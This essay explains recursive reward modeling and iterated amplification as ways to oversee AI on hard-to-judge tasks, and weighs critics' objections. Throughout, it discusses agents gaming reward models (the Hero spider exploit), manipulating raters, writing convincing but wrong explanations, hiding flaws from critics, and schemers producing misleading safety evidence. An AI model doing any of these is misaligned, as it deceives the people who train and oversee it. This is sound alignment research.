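# Can agents trained on narrow evaluation subtasks be built up to harder tasks?

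## What recursive reward modeling proposes

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. People first train agents (AI systems that take actions toward a goal) on easier, narrower tasks, chiefly ones that help with judging. These agents then help people judge the work of another agent as they train it on a harder task, and that agent may in turn help them judge something harder still. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method. Most of the researchers worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and they wanted agents that act as their users intend, including on tasks the users do not fully understand.

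### Work that people cannot judge

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. For a few tasks a program can supply it, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list is in order. For most others, people supply it by demonstrating the task or judging what the system did. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that people can do neither for some tasks. Nobody can take in enough of a national economy, or of a large computer network under attack, to judge whether an agent is managing it well. Waiting for the results can be too slow for training, since a new transit system, for example, takes about ten years to show its worth. A measure that is easy to collect, such as how satisfied users say they are, could be used instead, but an agent trained hard on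 it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

A judge may be unable to evaluate an output for several reasons. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code (too technical), a corporate network or a folded protein (too complex), the internal activations of a neural network (too many numbers) and a new gene released into an ecosystem (effects appear too slowly).

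Those cases are exotic, but the same problem now affects ordinary ones. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues paid 475 people to research online whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's family of language models, were accurate. Over 1,918 sentences, the raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The reference answers came from other, more careful human raters, so people were able to judge these sentences. But the task was beyond the non-specialist raters whom one can easily hire by the hour, and training relies on raters of that kind.

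### Reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling builds on reward modeling, in which a person looks at samples of an agent's behaviour and gives feedback, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts. A separate reward model learns from this feedback to predict the person's judgement as a number. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to get a higher number. These steps happen at the same time, so as the agent's behaviour changes, the person judges new samples and the reward model adjusts. The person does not have to watch everything, because the reward model scores the rest. The person also does not have to know how to do the task. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), a podcast interview, Leike said he can tell from a video whether an agent has done a backflip, though he could not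 do one himself.

A reward model imitates a judge imperfectly. In the Atari game *Hero*, a player earns points by shooting spiders. Leike described an agent that learned to stand close to a spider, start to fire and turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model scored this as a hit about to happen, so the agent did it over and over. More feedback fixed the problem, because anyone watching could see that the spider was still there. More feedback does not help when the person cannot see what went wrong. Newer reward models have a similar problem. Many of them are language models that write out their verdicts, and *OpenReward* (2025) identifies their weakness as a lack of the knowledge needed to judge long, complex outputs.

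### The procedure, level by level

Leike and colleagues describe a sequence of agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.

1. People train A₁ by plain reward modeling, with no help. Its job therefore has to be one whose results they can judge by themselves.
2. People train A₂ on a harder task. They still give the feedback, but now A₁ assists them. It might fetch background information, condense a large amount of data, interpret what is going on inside A₂, or solve a small problem that the person has carved off.
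3. A₂ assists people while they train A₃, and in general Aₖ₋₁ assists while they train Aₖ.

A₁ learns to help judge A₂'s results, which is a different task from A₂'s own, not a small version of it. The scheme can only progress to harder tasks if this evaluation task is simpler and narrower than A₂'s task. The hope that it usually will be depends on the assumption that judging results is easier than producing them.

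In practice, people would first break the hard task into easier ones, then train agents starting with the easiest. Leike's example in the interview is an agent that designs computer chips. Its diagram is too complicated for even an expert in chip design to understand fully, but the expert knows which criteria matter, such as how many operations the chip performs per second and how it handles heat. A separate helper agent assists with each criterion, for example by producing a report on the chip's thermal properties. If the report is too hard to judge, people break up its evaluation in the same way, until they reach tasks they know how to judge. They train the agents for those tasks first, and move up a level when they are satisfied with them.

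The chain of A₁, A₂, A₃ therefore becomes a branching tree, with people giving feedback throughout. Using the whole tree to evaluate everything the chip designer does would be impractical, so people would train one model to predict what the humans and helpers in the tree would conclude. That model would be the chip designer's reward model.

Leike and colleagues allow the agents to be trained together, and to share parameters or be copies of a single model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the agents as one model at successive points in its training, but notes that they could also be entirely different models.

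The people who run the procedure do a smaller share of the judging at each higher level, so they have to trust the helpers with more of the detail. They also need a complete list of criteria. If nobody checks how the chip handles heat, training doesn't reward the agent for handling it well, and the design may or may not do so. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list while another looks for omissions. By the time of the interview, Leike thought this was a very long way off and expected human experts to write the lists for a long while. He also thought that many tasks would need only three to five levels.

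### The novel

The main example in the 2018 proposal is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To give it a reward, someone would have to read each novel from beginning to end and assess it, and training would call for a great many novels. Leike and colleagues hand parts of the reading to an assistant agent, with evaluation subtasks such as these:

- **Summarising the plot.** The helper reports what happens in a finished book and does not have to invent any of it.
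- **Checking spelling and grammar.** It can go sentence by sentence, mostly by settled rules, without caring about the story.
- **Summarising how the characters develop.** It follows a handful of people through events that somebody else made up.
- **Assessing the flow of the prose.** It can take a passage at a time, even if the plot makes no sense.

Each subtask concerns one aspect of the book and requires far less writing than the book does. Leike and colleagues remark that most educated people could do this work, even though most could not write a good novel. The person training the novelist reads the reports and turns them into feedback.

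The example is more persuasive about checking spelling than about summarising the plot. To reward the summariser, a person has to know whether its summary is accurate, which seems to require having read the book. One could train the summariser on novels the judges already know and hope it stays accurate on strange new ones written by a machine. Or one could add another level of helpers to check the summary chapter by chapter. Leike and colleagues say only that people would train the helpers by reward modeling too. The person using the helpers' reports also has to answer the hardest question, whether the book is any good, from those reports alone.

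The other example, an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, looks easier in this respect. The helper acts as a reviewer and checks that the experiments were sound and that the paper is clear, original and faithful to its results. People already do this job for academic journals.

### Two kinds of reuse

Leike said in the interview that he hoped agents for easy tasks would let you "scaffold your way up to solving harder and harder tasks". That can happen in two quite different ways.

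The novel example reuses the summariser as an evaluator. The summariser affects the novelist only through the scores, by changing what the person notices and therefore what the reward model learns. It could also be reused as a component, where the trained agent, or the skill it learned, does part of the harder work. Inside the novelist, the summariser could keep track of the story so far while the novelist drafts chapter thirty, and the grammar checker could correct the draft. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, a 2025 paper on having models criticise criticism, makes a similar distinction between earlier studies that split up tasks for the models that do the work and those that did so for reward models. It places recursive reward modeling in the second group.

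Recursive reward modeling needs to reuse trained agents only as evaluators, not as components of the agent doing the harder task. The two uses are easy to confuse, partly because agents that share parameters could become useful for both. For example, a network that has learned to spot sagging plots may also write fewer of them. The two uses also fail differently. A competent judge can mark down a bad chapter produced by a bad component, but with a bad evaluator, the novelist trains toward whatever the evaluator wrongly scores highly, much as the *Hero* agent did with its spiders. An experiment in which simple skills combine into complex ones is therefore little evidence that simple judges can oversee complex work, and success at judging doesn't prove that the skills combine.

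### Iterated amplification splits the task itself

Recursive reward modeling divides only the evaluation of a task. Suppose A₂ proposes a plan, which it may produce by any method. A₁ might name the plan's most serious weakness, and the person then decides whether the weakness is real, how much it matters and what score the plan deserves. A₁ does not work out or carry out any of the plan's steps.

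Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed at OpenAI in the same year, divides the task. A person takes a question that is too hard for the model and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the model answer those, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns, by supervised learning, to produce that answer directly from the question. This makes the model slightly better, so the person and the copies can together answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

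At first X answers at random and is no help. But H can answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers, which is enough to start the process. To save H time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the splitting with network security. A person who could not defend a whole network might still divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two could interact, and keep dividing until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

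Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems with a hand-written program in the place of H. One problem gives X a fixed shuffle σ of up to 64 items and asks where item x ends up after the shuffle has run many times over. The program splits the question in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where x lands after twelve shuffles, the program asks X where x lands after six, then where the item in that position lands after six more. X learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The program was needed only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, while the ordinary method used tens of millions of labelled examples. The result shows that a model can learn from a decomposition somebody already has, but, as Christiano and colleagues say, it does not show whether people can find such decompositions for real problems.

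For the novel, amplification would have a person divide the writing, perhaps into an outline and chapters, and the next model would learn to produce the assembled book. Recursive reward modeling does not divide the writing. Leike and colleagues see a tradeoff between the two approaches. A model that learns from an expert's reasoning should be easier to interpret and trust, but it may not be able to compete if that reasoning is poor. An agent trained only on judgements of its results can find methods that no expert would have thought of, including ones that the expert would have forbidden.

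Recursive reward modeling overlaps with iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues' example of a realistic use of amplification is comparing two transit designs, which is itself an evaluation task. They also expect that in many important applications X would learn from a reward function instead of finished answers. Leike and colleagues accordingly class their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised learning. The methods differ in that splitting a task produced answers for X to imitate in the toy experiments, while in recursive reward modeling it produces a score for the agent to maximize.

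### A research direction

Leike and colleagues reported no experiments on the recursive part. They call the programme a research direction, stress that its success "is not guaranteed", and warn against treating it as a plan that only needs to be carried out to produce well-behaved agents. A year later, Leike said in the interview that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage".

He also explained why it was hard to test. A good test task has to be too hard for people to judge directly, or the helpers have nothing to contribute, yet easy enough for existing systems to learn. Few tasks met both conditions in 2019. He suggested creating an artificial one in chess by pretending that no program can recognise checkmate and asking an amateur to judge, with a helper agent that colours in the squares under threat. But machines already played chess well, so success would not have made them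 more capable. AI systems have advanced greatly since then, which should make suitable tasks easier to find. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compared recursive reward modeling with two other ways of extending human supervision (debate between AI systems, and reward models that score each step of reasoning) and found too little evidence to rank the three for agents in real use.

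## The case that narrow helpers can be built up into capable agents

Leike and colleagues had no experiments on the recursive part, so they had to argue that it could work. They compare their argument to mathematical induction, which proves that a statement is true of every positive whole number by showing that it is true of 1 and that whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next.

### An induction with five conditions

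The argument is an induction on the claim that people can trust agent Aₖ to do its task as they intend. The base case is A₁, which people can train by plain reward modeling because they can judge its results unaided. For the inductive step, suppose that people can trust Aₖ₋₁ to help them judge what Aₖ does. The reward model learns the judgements they make with that help, and training produces an Aₖ that people can trust as well.

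In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) sorts tasks into levels by how much help people need to judge them reliably. People can judge a level 1 task alone, a level 2 task with an assistant trained only on level 1 tasks, and a level 3 task with a level 2 assistant. For example, few people could find all the bugs in a large code base, but most programmers can confirm a bug once an assistant points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. So writing the code base is a level 2 task. If proving the bug exists takes a complicated test case, the person needs another assistant to look for mistakes in the test case, and writing the code base becomes a level 3 task.

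Every step relies on reward modeling working. The reward model has to learn what people want accurately enough, which Leike and colleagues list as an assumption. The agent then has to do what the model's scores reward, which they admit can fail even when the scores are right. Each step also needs five further conditions.

1. Judging results is easier than producing them, at every level. Leike and colleagues assume this for "many tasks we want to solve", where "easier" can mean less labour or fewer insights. The induction needs it at each level that people actually use, including levels where the work to judge is itself a judgement.
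2. The evaluation subtasks are simpler and narrower than the task, and together they cover it. Leike and colleagues state both halves.
3. Helpers stay accurate on the harder outputs they meet. Leike and colleagues do not list this as a condition. They do warn that machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on, and they suggest training all the agents together so that each one sees the right material.
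4. The parts can be put together. Leike and colleagues say that the user must combine the helpers' reports into one evaluation, but not why the user would be able to. Christiano and colleagues state the counterpart for iterated amplification and call it their key assumption: a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy.
5. Errors stay bounded. Leike and colleagues pose this as an open question. A helper's small mistakes might cause larger ones in the next agent, or the process might correct itself, for instance if some agents train specifically to look for mistakes.

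The argument counts as induction only if the condition on errors holds, because trustworthiness, unlike a property proved by mathematical induction, can weaken from one step to the next. If each level is slightly less trustworthy than the one below, every step can look fine while the top of the hierarchy is useless. Leike expected many tasks to need only three to five levels, which would make this much less worrying.

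The main support for the claim that parts can be put together is an analogy with human organisations. Leike and colleagues imagine a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below, with help from other teams, so that the whole company can do work that nobody in it could do or even evaluate alone. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no office politics and can work one after another when a task does not divide into parallel jobs. The copies also need not be efficient, since if ten together do 10% better than one, the next model still has something better to learn from.

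That last point is less reassuring for recursive reward modeling. Even if a judge catches 10% more flaws, an agent trained hard against it can still learn to produce the flaws it misses. Companies can also learn from their customers and bank balances that their internal evaluations have gone wrong, while recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks where such signals are missing or come too late. Leike said in the 2023 talk that human institutions seem to evaluate worse at higher levels, and gave economic policy as an example.

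### The analogy with complexity theory

To support the assumption that judging is easier, Leike and colleagues draw on complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. One example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip on a map of towns and roads that visits every town exactly once. You can check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the towns, but finding one may take a very long search. There are about 60 million billion ways to order twenty towns in a circle. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but every known method can take exponential time on the worst maps.

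NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems.

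In these terms, ordinary reward modeling is a search for something that passes a person's check, φ:

∃x. φ(x)

The symbols read "there is an x such that φ is true of x". The agent proposes x and the person does the checking. A helper adds a second quantifier:

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

This reads "there is an x such that, for all y, φ is true of x and y". Leike described the formula as a game in the comments under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a LessWrong post announcing the proposal. In this game, x is one agent's plan and y is the largest weakness that another agent can name. If the person approves the plan despite this weakness, the planner wins. Otherwise, the critic wins.

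The game could spare the person from checking every possible weakness, which "for all y" requires and nobody can do. If the critic always finds the worst weakness, a plan that survives it would survive the others too, so the person only has to consider that one. Another level adds another "there is", for instance a reply showing that the alleged weakness is harmless. A game with k levels has k alternating quantifiers.

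All of this is true of ideal players. Christiano, replying in the same thread, called the analogy loose because the agents do not really find the best move at each step. If the critic is a trained model that sometimes misses the worst weakness, a plan that passes may still have a serious one. Training then rewards the planner for plans whose flaws the critic misses.

The analogy also leaves out learning, since trial and error may not find a good plan even when one exists. The belief that P and NP differ concerns the worst cases of problems as they grow without limit, so it is irrelevant to whether a particular editor can judge a particular novel more easily than a model can write one. φ also stands for a check that is fast and always right, whereas people make mistakes.

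Leike and colleagues also suggest that recursive reward modeling can cover a very general space of tasks, because almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about has a finite number of alternating quantifiers. But being able to express a task in this form doesn't mean that agents can solve it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, needs only two quantifiers, "for every" and "there are", and mathematicians have failed to settle it since 1742. By the time of the 2023 talk, Leike thought that plenty of tasks probably lie outside the hierarchy. He hoped that AI systems trained on tasks inside it would find some other way to handle the rest.

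A result in complexity theory shows that a weak checker can catch false claims from a far more powerful prover by asking it randomly chosen follow-up questions. An audience member at that talk mentioned this result, but said that the proof depends on translating the problem into algebra and that they had been unable to think of an equivalent for ordinary tasks.

### Yes-or-no questions

Leike and colleagues admit an exception to the rule that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The answer to a yes-or-no question is only one word, but judging it can take as much work as answering the question yourself. They reply that the user can also demand an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

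The exception matters because a helper's verdict may itself be a yes-or-no answer. If A₁ reports only that chapter twelve of the novel is bad, whoever judges A₁ has to read the chapter. If A₁ instead reports that a character who died in chapter three speaks in chapter twelve, the judge only has to check two pages. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes the whole problem as one of yes-or-no judgements with no answer key, such as whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions.

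The reply stops working when the question is whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every place exactly once, and the answer is no. If the map has such a trip, the trip itself is a perfect explanation. If it doesn't, nobody knows a general way to produce a proof short enough to check quickly, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

Leike took up a related case in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. An AI system can use statistical tests to become confident that a large number is prime, but a critic has to find a divisor to refute the claim, which is much harder. Leike answers that the system can explain to people how the tests work, and that people can accept this as sufficient evidence. He sees a deeper problem when a system has a reliable intuition that it cannot explain, such as a prediction of how a new drug will affect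 the body. A helper can only point out the lack of evidence. People then have to reject the answer, which protects them if the system is lying but discards a correct answer if the intuition is sound.

Rewarding explanations also rewards those that merely convince. Leike's former team at OpenAI ran an experiment on this, which he described in the 2024 talk. The researchers trained one model to write correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that convinced a small checker model, another to write wrong solutions that convinced it, and the checker to tell right from wrong. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem got better and faster at telling whether a solution was right. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people got worse at this. The result supports the reply, since explanations that were easier for a small model to check were also easier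 for people to check. But the models that learned to be checkable solved fewer problems than they could have, and the training used known answers, which the hard tasks lack.

### The amplification experiments

Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems to test whether a model can work up from easy questions to hard ones without correct answers or an outside score to learn from. AlphaZero, an earlier program that taught itself board games, had improved through a similar cycle, but it could learn from who won. One of the five problems was the repeated shuffle. The other four were working out a variable from a list of up to 64 definitions that refer to one another, finding the distance between two points in a network, finding which label belongs to the tree containing a given point, and adding up a function's values over all the strings that fit a pattern.

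The pattern problem is the simplest example of the splitting. A pattern such as `0**1**` matches every six-digit binary string whose first digit is 0 and fourth is 1. H, the hand-written program that stands in for a person, fills the first gap (`*`) with a 0 and then with a 1, queries the model X for the function's sum over each of the two resulting patterns, and adds the two sums. Once no gaps remain, H looks up the function's value, which is always correct.

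In training, the model that had learned to imitate H split each question only once, so X could handle deeper questions only after it had learned the shallower ones. The problems started at size 8 and grew toward 64, increasing whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The model that learned from correct answers also needed problems that grew in a similar way.

Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the shuffle by depth, from shuffling two or three times up to shuffling 32 to 63 times. H needs no help at the lowest depth, and accuracy there soon approached 100%. At each further depth, the imitator and X together did slightly worse than X alone did one depth below, because they needed several answers from X to all be correct. X alone did slightly worse than the combination it was copying. Training still progressed to greater depths despite these losses,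 though amplification took roughly twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers.

This is evidence that errors can stay bounded over several levels, but the setting was about as favorable as possible. The lookups were never wrong. The researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion would also come up reasonably often, and they note that the designer of a realistic system would have to arrange this. In its summary, OpenAI says the method assumes that a person can split a piece of the task into clear components and can do very small instances of the task. Here the program guaranteed both. Because X learned by copying answers, the experiments also did not test whether judging an answer is easier than producing one.

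### Leike's later defences

By 2022 Leike was at OpenAI and defending a more modest claim. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he grants that recursive reward modeling will not scale indefinitely, but argues that it only has to scale far enough to supervise an AI system that does alignment research (research on how to make AI systems behave as intended). That system could then help with the remaining problems. It would not have to compete in a market, so it would not matter much if this kind of training made it less capable. The induction then needs only a few levels in one field, which is much easier to believe than induction that continues indefinitely.

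Leike's case that judging is easier in that field rests on examples from other fields. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the job takes. I don't think these examples should count for much. A sport that nobody could follow would have no spectators, so the examples come from places where judging has to be easy. Leike himself gives the counterexample of nutritional supplements, where buyers have no laboratory to test what they buy and many products do not do what the label claims.

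His best figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Committees that agree can also both be wrong, and nobody had trained the writers over many thousands of attempts to get past these reviewers.

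Leike accepts that work can be harder to judge than to produce when its writer is hostile. For example, if reviewers cannot safely run some code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw that somebody has deliberately hidden in it. He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, people with good ideas could not convince each other of them, and the field would be in trouble even without AI. However, that bad consequence is not a reason to think that alignment research is easier to judge than to do.

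In the essay, Leike proposes not to depend on helpers staying accurate on harder outputs. He says people are "flying blind" once they rely on a model's training carrying over to new tasks and stop evaluating what it does. He would rather keep checking a random sample of the work, including the helpers' own, even after the system is in use. In the 2023 talk, though, he described how this could fail. A system may be better than its trainers at identifying which level a task is on, so it could identify a level 4 task when its trainers are equipped only for level 3, and then do anything. He said he did not know how people would work out the levels.

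In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview by Filan (2023), Leike also described building the research agent from trained skills reused as components. Each skill would cover a small task, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to do next, and people would then combine them using some general recipe. Filan objected that nobody can decide what to do next without the whole project in mind. Leike replied that the instructions could include the broader goals, and that people could judge whether a suggestion looked promising without waiting years to see how the project turned out. This keeps the training tasks small, but the person judging the suggestion still needs to have the whole project in mind.

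In the 2024 talk, Leike reported on a helper that judges, a model his team had trained to point out bugs in code. The team trained it on programs in which people had deliberately put bugs, and it found clearly more of them than ordinary ChatGPT did. The team then gave its criticisms to people who had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. On average they did better than people who didn't get the criticisms, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He hoped that a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

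## Two objections: the pieces do not add up, or they are not needed

The case for recursive reward modeling depends on people being able to divide a hard judgement into narrow pieces and combine the answers. Some critics think most hard problems cannot be divided this way. Others think developers do not need to divide them, because a model trained on a broad enough range of tasks that people can check will also do well on tasks they cannot.

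### What real organisations suggest

Leike and colleagues imagined a well-run company to support the claim that the parts can be put together. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked at several start-ups, thinks that real companies are evidence against that claim. He criticises the idealised form of iterated amplification, in which a person has only a short time to work on a problem but can delegate subproblems to assistants, who can delegate smaller ones in turn. He regards this as a bureaucracy and expects it to have the same faults as real ones. In his view, most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, so better intentions would not fix much. Good coordinators are scarce, and jobs can rarely be separated cleanly enough for each person to work without knowing about the rest.

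In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who knows little law needs to write a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract than the two of them would together. People have had this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it, but he thinks they still have no good general solution.

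An engineer who agreed with him said that design projects are hard to divide. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of the whole. The best way to fix a problem with the laser may be to change the algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises that the customer needs something slightly different. Nobody who sees only the laser or only the chip will find these solutions. The engineer expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

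Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, since assembly lines work. But a scheme that depends on splitting has to split every subproblem, and one that people cannot split without missing something crucial may ruin the result. He also thought an early trial, in which people passed programming puzzles down a line, went as badly as he would have predicted.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that copies of an AI model differ from employees in more ways than having no office politics. The copies only have to work out a good way of cooperating once, because every copy then knows it, whereas a company has to teach each new employee. There can also be vastly more copies than employees. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members. Wei Dai, who was sceptical of the scheme, added that economists' theories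 of how economies are organised and why markets are inefficient all assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear.

Wentworth accepted the point about learning to cooperate, but thought anyone whose proposal relied on it should say so and test it. The other replies did not persuade him. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Organisations also seem to get worse as they grow.

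He also worries about which messages reach the top. An assistant far down the hierarchy might ignore its question and report that the person in charge urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each level may pass it up, whether or not it is true. In a very large hierarchy, the person at the top may receive whatever the others found hardest to ignore, even if all of them were trying to help.

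These arguments mostly concern dividing the work. Recursive reward modeling divides only the evaluation, so one agent could design the whole device with everything in mind. The difficulty then moves to the judge. If a fault shows up only when somebody compares the laser with the customer's needs, a helper that checks lasers and a helper that checks requirements could both miss it. The contract example is less damaging. An owner can pay a second lawyer to review what the first one wrote, which is close to what recursive reward modeling proposes. The review is useful even though the owner may forget to mention an important fact about the business.

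### Easy to make, hard to check

Wentworth also disputes the assumption that judging is easier than producing. The analogy with complexity theory relies on NP, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy supports the assumption much less than it seems to.

His counterexample is that it is easier to write a program that halts than to check whether an arbitrary program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can write a program that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every possible program whether it halts.

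Christiano answered that people can refuse work they cannot check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and somebody brings you one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, you can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

Wentworth replied that this fails if the producer is trying to fool you, since it will look for work that seems obviously fine and isn't. Christiano's answer is that a helper can point out a hidden flaw, so that a person only has to confirm it. Another participant in the discussion objected that confirming one flaw after another doesn't show that none are left. When the helper stops finding flaws, the work may be sound, or it may still have flaws that the helper can't find.

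The two also disagreed about what the evidence shows. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. He asked for examples where they could not. Wentworth said he would not expect to notice such examples even if they were common, because people would struggle to verify them. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, somebody who claims to have found a security hole can also prove it by breaking in. This is a good answer to Wentworth's objection for software, but there is no equivalent proof for flaws in a long novel or an economic policy.

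In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy it generally is to check work. If checking is easy, people can delegate almost anything. Leike had used consumer products as evidence that it is easy, since buyers can compare phones they could not build. Wentworth considers things he has bought for his house, including a keyboard, a monitor and a refrigerator, and thinks such goods are often bad in ways that buyers fail to notice, for instance in their ergonomics.

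One reply to him was that hidden flaws matter only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. That is correct if the only question is which task is easier. But recursive reward modeling also requires the judge to be able to evaluate the work, which can be too hard for the judge even when it is easier than producing the work.

### Trustworthy parts in an untrustworthy whole

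Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also objects to Christiano's scheme because, even if small agents could combine into a capable system, that system might not share their good intentions.

He compares it to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room following written rules for manipulating symbols. The rules let the room as a whole hold a conversation in Chinese. But if the room orders dinner, the person inside can't make it order something they like. Similarly, if a crowd of good people carried out the steps of a computer program by hand without any of them knowing what the program was for, their goodness would have no effect on what it did.

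Yudkowsky illustrates this with agents that each work for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. The only way he could see was for the agents to run some larger process that understood calculus while they did not. They then could not tell whether that process was using the method for good or ill.

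Christiano replied that he does not assume a system is safe because its parts are. He thinks systems go wrong when some process inside them searches hard for results people would not want. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that this would put the scheme "back to square one". He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle this by finding and trying simple tasks on which they expected different results.

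They also discussed checking that a system does only what people asked for. Running a program can show whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also, for example, uses the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Yudkowsky saw one great attraction in Christiano's scheme, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no hidden additional ones. But he thought perfect copying would take a dangerously powerful system, because imitating somebody exactly is often harder than outperforming them. For example, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one.

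Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect copies. He wanted a smarter overseer to inspect the weaker agent's reasoning and detect unwanted side effects. Earlier rounds of amplification would have to produce that overseer, so his answer works only if the induction works.

Recursive reward modeling doesn't even aim for a perfect copy of a person, since A₂ learns to get a high score rather than to imitate. Yudkowsky expected that a system trained to get people's approval would learn to manipulate them if it was much smarter than they were. But the person judging A₂, unlike the person in Searle's room, knows what the task is for and decides what counts as success. This is a good reply for the first few levels, but it becomes weaker as the person comes to depend on reports that they can only check with other reports.

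### Judgements that are wrong together

Leike's later defence avoids some of these problems by requiring only that the method scale far enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that alignment research is an especially bad case for such supervision. In the paper's view, even if the AI systems are not scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals), they could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that the next AI system is safe.

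Some subtasks will still need judgement. Suppose one piece of evidence on whether the next agent is scheming is an experiment on a model that researchers deliberately gave a flaw to study it. Somebody has to decide how relevant the experiment is to the new agent, and experts may disagree. If that judgement is wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues say that recursive reward modeling, iterated amplification and debate all assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask.

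They concede that splitting a task is still useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. This may concede too much. Suppose a person judges a whole task correctly 70% of the time and each of its ten subtasks correctly 95% of the time. If all ten judgements have to be right and the errors are independent, the person will succeed only about 60% of the time, so splitting the task makes their judgement less reliable.

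The other part of the problem is combining the judgements. In the Institute's example, an agent produces ten research papers, and each gives some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, such as the persona selection model, without anybody realising how much depends on it.

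Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that before the papers, scheming and not scheming seem equally likely. Each paper reports a favourable result, which is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent means multiplying the threes together:

3¹⁰ = 59,049

The odds against scheming are then 59,049 to 1, a probability of scheming of about 0.002%.

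Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming agent would get favourable results just as often as an honest one. Compared with an honest agent, a schemer's chance of getting all ten favourable results is now:

0.9 × (1 ÷ 59,049) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

So the odds against scheming are only about 10 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times higher than the first answer. Even a thousand more papers that rely on the same theory would hardly help.

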